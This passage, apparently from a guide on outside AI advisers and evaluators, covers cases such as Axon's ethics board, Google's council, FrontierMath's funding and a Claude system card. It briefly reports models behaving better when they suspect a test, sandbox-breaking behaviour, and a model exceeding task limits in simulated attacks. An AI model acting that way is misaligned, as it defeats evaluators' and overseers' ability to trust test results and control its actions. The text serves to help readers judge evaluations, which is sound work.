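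The misreading credited OpenAI and Anthropic with a level of scrutiny they had not undergone, although the system card had not claimed it. METR also stood to gain from the misreading, because "auditor" is a more prestigious title than "pilot tester", so it gave up some prestige by clarifying. The clarification did not obviously reduce METR's access. METR criticised nobody, told the companies it was still interested in formal evaluations, and went on to do much deeper work for both.

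METR could not publish its findings, but it corrected the mistake by describing the terms on which it had worked. It took about a year to do so, which gave the wrong description time to spread. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing a short account of its role on the day of the launch, while journalists are still writing about it. Brundage and colleagues do count METR's later review of Anthropic's sabotage report as a basic audit, but that review does not support the older claim about GPT-4.

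### Google's council, which ended before it met

On 26 March 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) introduced eight outsiders who would advise Google on problems such as facial recognition. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, planned four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions. Google ended the council nine days after the announcement, before its first meeting.

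The dispute was about one member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Google employees objected to her views on transgender people, and their petition to remove her gained almost 2,500 signatures, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). Google dropped the whole council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

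Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, announced four days after Google named him to the council that he had declined the invitation. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, had not known who else would be on the council. He called James's appointment a "grave error" and disclosed that he had privately recommended her removal, according to Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019). But he decided to stay, arguing that it was better to try to make a difference before resigning.

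Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher then at the University of Bath, also wanted to stay. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019), she wrote that Google had asked the council to "stress test" its draft policy on face recognition for a full day, about a quarter of the time it wanted from members. She thought the members would have tested it well, and that the public was less safe without the meeting. She also stressed that the council was never meant to control the company. Her account is good evidence of what Google asked of her, but nobody can know whether Google would have changed the policy.

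Google used eight distinguished names in its announcement before receiving any advice, and within days the names were a liability. Members were free to speak, and several did, but only as individuals, because the council had never met and had no shared position. When the council collapsed, Google was left with the same draft policy and no outside test of it. The announcement remains online with a note about the council's end, and it still lists Acquisti as a member.

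Advisers can avoid part of this trouble by refusing to let a company publish their names until they have read the final list of members. Bryson had received the list but put off reading it because she was busy. Reading it would have taken a few minutes, and any member who objected could have told Google before the appointments became public.

### Axon's board and the armed drone

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, gave its advisers a more substantial role. When it launched its AI Ethics Board in 2018, it named eight members, including police chiefs, privacy specialists and academics, and promised one or two public reports a year on their work. One member was Miles Brundage, who later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*.

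Axon used the board's work in its marketing. It announced a system that reads car number plates as the first in its industry built from the ground up with an "ethical design", using guidelines from the board. The press release quoted a board member, Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University. He warned that plate readers endanger civil liberties and argued that companies like Axon had a duty to build in safeguards, but he did not praise the system. Even so, quoting an independent professor's warning helped to support the claim in the headline, about a year before the first customer would receive the product.

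In return, the members of Axon's AI ethics board could publish their views and warn lawmakers about products that Axon was still planning. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and persuading the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media.

The arrangement failed over a drone armed with a Taser. The board spent more than a year on a proposal for police to use the drone where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small pilot, but it also set out the controls it would want if Axon went ahead. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a different plan, to place armed drones and surveillance cameras in schools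 and other public places.

The board had never considered that use. Friedman "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). When private pleas failed, the board publicly criticised the plan, and on 6 June nine of its 12 members resigned. They wrote that they had always known they were only advisers and that Axon had rejected their advice before. But they could not accept that Axon had bypassed its promise to consult them, and they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

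Axon paused the project the same day. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Smith regretted that some members had withdrawn before the company had heard or addressed their technical questions. That criticism is weak, because the members had spent a year on the earlier proposal and Axon had given them no chance to question the new one. Still, anyone who resigns should expect the company to describe it as a refusal to talk.

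Axon did not drop the idea after the pause. In September 2022 it set up a new advisory council. Axon calls the council independent, but one of the company's executive vice-presidents leads it. By September 2023, The Markup could find no public reports from the new council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. By then Axon had also said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons and had bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker, but it had not shipped an armed drone to any customer.

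Axon also returned to facial recognition. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could detect about 7,000 people on police watch lists, according to Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Smith called the trial early field research and argued that the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. Friedman asked Axon to publish the evaluations behind that claim. Edmonton's police commission expected a report on the trial before any further step, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*.

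### OpenAI's council and adult content in ChatGPT

OpenAI named the eight members of its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, while it was under scrutiny over how it protected young users. The FTC had opened an inquiry the month before, as Ammon News' *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry* reported. The council gave OpenAI a public response to the scrutiny.

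OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) listed the members' university and hospital posts and cited the members in support of the company's new parental controls. OpenAI wrote that it had consulted individual members about which controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager seemed to be in distress, and that their feedback had shaped the tone of those messages. This account of their influence is specific and believable, but it covers work that several of them did informally before the council existed.

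OpenAI also wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". This is fair to the members because it makes clear that they did not approve ChatGPT. It also means that OpenAI did not promise to follow their advice, or even to respond to it. The announcement does not state whether members are paid or whether they may criticise the company in public. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the members are paid consultants or volunteers, and OpenAI should clarify this wherever it cites them.

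Hours after the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council's members had already expressed strong reservations about this "adult mode" when they met OpenAI's representatives in January 2026 to discuss it, and they learned that OpenAI was going ahead anyway.

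Unnamed people who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal* described the members' reaction as unanimous and furious, according to its report *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, which appeared in Hindustan Times. They said the members warned that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to access them. One member, they said, pointed to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot and said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

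OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at one point classified 12% of minors as adults, which supported the worry about children. At that rate, about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million users under 18 would be let into adult chats. A company spokeswoman responded that the system performed about as well as others in the industry but could never be perfect.

In March OpenAI delayed the launch, planned for the first quarter, but said it still intended to release the feature. It said other products had priority, while the *Journal*'s sources also mentioned internal concerns and technical problems. The council may have contributed to the delay, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much.

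OpenAI published the members' names with a link to a popular safety feature, but their objections came out two months late, through anonymous sources and without a text that anyone could check. The Decoder describes a unanimous vote, whereas the *Journal*'s account mentions only unanimous warnings at a meeting, so it is unclear whether the members voted. Axon's board, by contrast, could cite a vote of 8–4 and a recommendation. A council that disagrees with a company should therefore put its view in writing at the time, with the number of members on each side, even if it does not plan to publish it.

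The list of members has also changed. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* reported eight at the launch, including Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski. By June 2026, OpenAI's announcement listed six, without those two, but still had its original date and the phrase "this initial group". They may have left for reasons unrelated to adult mode, but new readers would think the council had started with six members. If a member did leave in protest, OpenAI could remove their name in the same way.

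### Legal protection for outside advisers who speak out

An adviser who criticises a developer openly has less legal protection than an employee who does the same. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic risks at large AI developers if their work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. It probably doesn't cover a council member on a consulting contract. British whistleblowing law protects "workers", which generally leaves out volunteers and people who are genuinely self-employed.

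The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive is broader because it also covers contractors, self-employed people and volunteers. It protects them when they report breaches of EU law, including, since August 2026, breaches of the AI Act. It would help an adviser who discovered that a developer had hidden a serious incident from regulators, but not a psychologist who thinks a lawful product is a bad idea, which is the more common kind of disagreement.

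Two American rules give outsiders narrower help. A 2016 federal law lets contractors and consultants reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Under a 2014 Supreme Court ruling, employees of a listed company's contractors can claim protection from retaliation by their own employer if they report suspected fraud on shareholders. If Orrery's developer were listed, Larkfield could not lawfully dismiss a tester for reporting false safety claims in the developer's filings, but the developer might still stop hiring Larkfield.

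Non-disparagement clauses are a bigger practical obstacle. US labour law limits their use against many ordinary employees but does not protect independent contractors, so an outside adviser is mostly bound by what she signed. The clauses often remain in force after the contract ends. She can resign but may be unable to explain why, and the company can then describe her departure however it likes.

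### Whether resignation is the adviser's main power

Advisers cannot vote a product down, so people often argue that their real power is to resign. Axon is the best evidence for this. An 8–4 vote and Friedman's pleas did not stop the announcement, but Axon halted the project the day nine members resigned. Advisers can also resign without the company's permission and without going to court.

But the announcement had already drawn heavy criticism before any members resigned. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose litigation director for surveillance had sat on the board, thanked the people who had protested on social media as well as the members who resigned. The resignations therefore helped to stop the project when the company was already under public pressure, and they might have achieved little without it. EFF described the plan as thwarted only "for now".

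The argument against resigning is that it removes the critic but leaves the publicity in place. The Axon case also supports this view. The nine members who resigned had valued the board for its "unparalleled view" of products that companies were still thinking about, and they lost that view when they left. In 2025 Friedman had to ask through the press for evaluations of facial recognition, which he could once have raised in a board meeting. Axon's press release about number plates, which quotes him, was still on the police news site Police1 after the board's reports had gone from Axon's website.

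This does not mean the nine should have stayed. Axon had just shown that it would ignore its duty to consult them on the most dangerous product they had discussed, so their future access was worth much less than before. If they had stayed, Axon could have presented the school drones as a project with an ethics board. Floridi's case for staying was stronger, because Google's council had not yet given any advice for the company to ignore. He also accepted that resigning might become the only solution if he failed to make a difference.

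Some critics think that the choice between staying and leaving matters less than advisers suppose. After Google's council ended, one expert whom MIT Technology Review consulted argued that ethics boards "at best provide insight and at worst cover", and that trust in technology companies requires outside opponents with real support. Axon's board is a partial exception, since it kept facial recognition off police cameras for several years. But it had influence only while Axon chose to listen, and bad publicity was the only penalty the company faced for stopping.

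Resignation works best as a credible threat. An adviser who has privately told the company what would make her leave can influence several decisions, while leaving can influence only one. The threat is much weaker from a single member, because a company can remove one name from a list, as the changes to OpenAI's page show. When nine members of a 12-person board left at once, the company could not hide it.

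An adviser who might resign should prepare while relations are still good. Dr Osei, on Orrery's safety council, could agree with other members that they will all leave if the developer launches a feature without answering their written objections. Her resignation letter should give her reasons, withdraw permission for any further use of her name, and list the existing pages she wants the developer to correct. She should also keep copies of everything the council was allowed to publish, and post them with the letter somewhere the developer does not control. The Axon members' statement is still available because they published it through the Policing Project, Friedman's centre at New York University. Having left, they were also free to publish a full report on the drones the following January.

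## Judging an endorsement from outside

Readers of an endorsement usually can't see the contract behind it or find out whether the adviser objected. The 40 schools that received Dr Hallam's slide knew only that a child psychiatrist seemed to approve of Orrery. How much her endorsement should change their minds depends on her skill, how the developer chose her and what it left out.

### The arithmetic of a favourable review

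Suppose a hospital buyer wants to know whether Orrery 2 is safe in one specific sense, such as never helping patients to harm themselves. Before reading any reviews, she puts the probability that it is safe at 0.5. Honest reviewers sometimes make mistakes, so assume that each gives a favourable verdict with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is not. These figures are invented, but the method works with any others.

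Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model is safe once she has seen some evidence:

P(safe | evidence) = P(evidence | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(evidence | safe) × P(safe) + P(evidence | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

The vertical bar means "given". The part before the division sign is the chance that the model is safe and the evidence appears. The part after it is that chance plus the chance that the model is unsafe and the evidence still appears. A starting probability of 0.5 cancels out, so the result for one favourable reviewer whom the developer chose in advance is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73.

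Now suppose the developer consults five reviewers and publishes only a favourable one. The buyer sees the same quotation, but she has learned only that at least one of the five was favourable. That is almost certain if the model is safe (1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997) and still likely if it is unsafe (1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83). The probability that the model is safe therefore rises only to 0.55, even though the quoted reviewer was honest.

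| What the developer did | Chance of this if safe | Chance of this if unsafe | Probability of safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose one reviewer in advance, who was favourable | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Consulted five and published only a favourable one | 0.9997 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Published all five, of which four were favourable | 0.41 | 0.028 | 0.94 |

In the last row, any of the five could be the critic, so the chances are 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 and 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7. Publishing four good reviews and one bad one persuades a careful reader far more than publishing a single good review.

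A buyer usually does not know how many reviewers the developer consulted. If she thinks one and five are equally likely, a single favourable quotation should raise her probability to 0.61. A more sceptical buyer who starts at 0.2 would reach 0.40 after a favourable review from someone the developer chose in advance, but only 0.23 after one the developer selected from five reviews.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

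The figure of 0.94 assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Real reviewers often use similar tests, get the same limited access and know one another. If all five reviews were favourable, the probability of safety would be 0.99 if the reviewers were independent, but 0.79 if there were an even chance that all five would give one shared verdict, right or wrong.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results can mislead every reviewer in the same way. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A second reviewer who uses a different method, such as examining incidents after release, can therefore add more than several reviewers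 who repeat the first one's tests.

### The TRUSTe seal

An endorsement should raise a reader's confidence only if safe products get it more often than unsafe ones. The seal that TRUSTe sold to websites to vouch for their privacy practices seems to have failed this condition. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared 924 certified sites with about 528,000 uncertified ones. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a new email address to measure the junk mail that followed, and checked the site's downloads for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

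By this measure, 94.6% of the certified sites were trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of the others. About 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones. A careful visitor should therefore have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

Edelman's explanation is that untrustworthy sites were keener to get the seal and TRUSTe did little to stop them. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves and charged up to $7,999 a year, so rejecting a site meant losing a fee. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and required no member to change anything as a result. A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, had only three untrustworthy sites among 287, though these numbers are too small to prove its seal was informative.

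TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected Edelman's findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because the certified sites could still be worse than average if the applicants were worse to begin with. TRUSTe also judged privacy practices, whereas SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, so a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail Edelman's test. Visitors who took the seal as a sign of general good conduct were relying on something TRUSTe had not checked.

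In November 2014 the FTC alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it promised, and that it had let clients keep calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, and the FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. The case showed that a seal can stay on a site for years after the checking has stopped, though it did not test Edelman's figures.

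### FrontierMath and its missing sponsor

Readers may also not know who paid for a test. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. FrontierMath measures ability, not safety, but like a safety endorsement, it was valuable to developers partly because it carried an outsider's name. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems, while other models had solved less than 2%.

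OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. The first four versions of Epoch AI's paper did not mention this, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The fifth version appeared on the day of the o3 announcement and thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Most people learned about the funding a month later, from the post. According to the post, many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it either. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, identified the post's writer as an Epoch AI contractor. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

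Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and answers, except the answers to 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside for independent tests. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

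OpenAI had promised not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. Commenters on the post pointed out that a ban on training would still let OpenAI use the problems to compare experimental models and choose the best.

Four months after the announcement, OpenAI released o3, and Epoch AI found that it scored about 10%. BusinessGhana reported that the 25% was probably an upper bound from a version that used more computing power, and that OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December, which matched Epoch AI's result. The gap between the scores is not evidence that OpenAI cheated, but readers of the December headline did not know which version had earned the 25% or who owned the questions.

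Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on its benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. According to the same page, in June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Disclosing who paid for a test helps readers judge bias, but it doesn't show that the test was accurate.

### Six checks, in order

A reader should first find out what the reviewer tested for and in which version of the model. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, suggest asking what the company claims, what it tested and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer such questions, but not that it reasons like a graduate student. The version also matters. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch,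 but the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). If the claim and the test do not match, the reader does not need to examine the endorsement further.

The next check is who gave the reviewer money, free access, shares or the hope of more work. Advertising law often requires developers to disclose these links, but the disclosure may be late or vague, as happened with FrontierMath. A dependent reviewer can be as uninformative as a selected one. If a reviewer would praise a safe model 95% of the time and an unsafe one 80% of the time, a favourable verdict raises a reader's probability that the model is safe only from 0.5 to 0.54.

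It then matters who chose the reviewer, and when. A developer that names its reviewer before the results exist cannot quietly replace that reviewer. Suppose Orrery's developer promises in March to publish Larkfield's findings, then launches the model without them. If an unfavourable result were the only possible reason, the probability that the model is safe would fall to 0.22. Delays can also have innocent causes, so the real probability would be higher, but the missing findings would still be a reason to lower the estimate.

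Readers should look for a statement of who controlled the text. METR opened its report on GPT-5 by disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it. Control over the test matters just as much. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes a joint exercise in 2025 in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote test tasks and translated data into Kiswahili. Its staff co-authored the final report, but there is no record that they ran any of the models. An institute named on a report may therefore have done anything from translating the questions to running the whole test.

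The fifth check is whether the reviewer has published their own report. This takes a few minutes, and a published report often contains answers to the earlier questions. If there is no report, a journalist can ask the reviewer whether the quotation is complete and whether they are free to answer.

Finally, a developer's favourable reviews are more believable if it also lets unfavourable ones appear. The best evidence that it does is an unfavourable review it has already let out. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes outside findings released with that model. The UK institute found that in a minority of cases the model went beyond its assigned task, including in simulated attacks on software suppliers, even when its instructions set clear limits. An official or a large customer can ask the developer how many outsiders reviewed this version and whether all of them may publish. If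 the developer won't answer, the buyer should treat the endorsement as a selected one.

### The checks applied to Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, in November 2026. In the system card, METR wrote that it was uncertain but thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic (quoted in Zvi, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

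| Check | What an outsider can find |
|---|---|
| Test and version | METR assessed the ability to do AI research, using an early version that was better at it than the released model |
| Payment | METR takes no fees from developers, but uses their models free |
| Choice of reviewer | Anthropic cited METR's testing for at least two earlier models in 2026, so it did not pick METR after seeing this result |
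| Control of the text | The card prints METR's conclusions in METR's words, but it is Anthropic's document |
| Reviewer's own report | METR had just published one on the overall pace of Anthropic's research, which focused on a later model |
| Unfavourable reviews | METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports before |

The passage does well on most of these checks, and it is slightly stronger because METR assessed an early version that was more capable than the released one. If METR doubted that the early version could automate AI research, the released one is less likely to do so. But part of METR's evidence was Anthropic's report of the model's results on internal tasks, which METR had not measured itself. Zvi suspects that METR could not run many tests of its own.

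The passage also supports only a narrow claim. METR's sentence is about full automation and does not address Anthropic's statement, in the same card, that using the model internally did not double the pace of its AI research. A reader who saw METR's name nearby might think METR had endorsed that statement too. Zvi thinks Anthropic could not be confident of it, because the estimated speedup was 1.88 times, with a margin of error from 1.62 to 2.28.

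Anthropic had used vaguer wording in the card for Fable 5.1, describing METR's findings as "consistent with" its own assessment that the risk from automated research was low. It had used almost the same phrase for the previous model. Findings can be consistent with a conclusion without giving it much support. For example, a test too short to reveal anything would also produce findings consistent with low risk. METR's own sentence in the 5.2 card is more useful because readers can see METR's doubts.

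Most customers will never read the card. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that external evaluators "including the AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR" had tested the model, but not what any of them found. That mention fails the first check, and a reader who has seen nothing else should not change their view of the model's safety because of the three names.

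### Safety-washing and its limit

Critics call the misleading use of safety work "safety-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. *Beware safety-washing*, a forum post, lists ways a company can do this, such as choosing the most convenient kind of safety research. Another is to set up a safety team and feature it in the media, or in conversations with people who care about safety, without giving it much power. The post argues that this gives the public a false sense of security and removes a reason to do the real work, because the company has already won customers' approval. The criticism applies directly to using advisers' names in marketing, which is much easier for a developer than delaying a release.

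Deciding that an endorsement is safety-washing does not show that the product is unsafe. In the example with five reviewers, the selected quotation raised the probability of safety from 0.5 to 0.55. Under those assumptions, it could never lower the probability, because safe models get good reviews more often than unsafe ones. An endorsement should lower a reader's confidence only if unsafe developers are more likely to obtain one, as Edelman found for websites. He had half a million sites to compare, but there are too few leading AI developers for a similar comparison, so any suspicion that an endorsement is a bad sign has to rest on evidence about the particular company.

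Self-interested claims also often turn out to be accurate. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent tests and found that most matched closely, so systematic exaggeration seemed rare. Even o3's 10% on FrontierMath was about five times the best score of earlier models. But anyone can rerun a test like GPQA, which discourages exaggeration, while few outsiders can repeat a confidential safety review. The less a reader can check, the more it matters how the developer chose what to publish.
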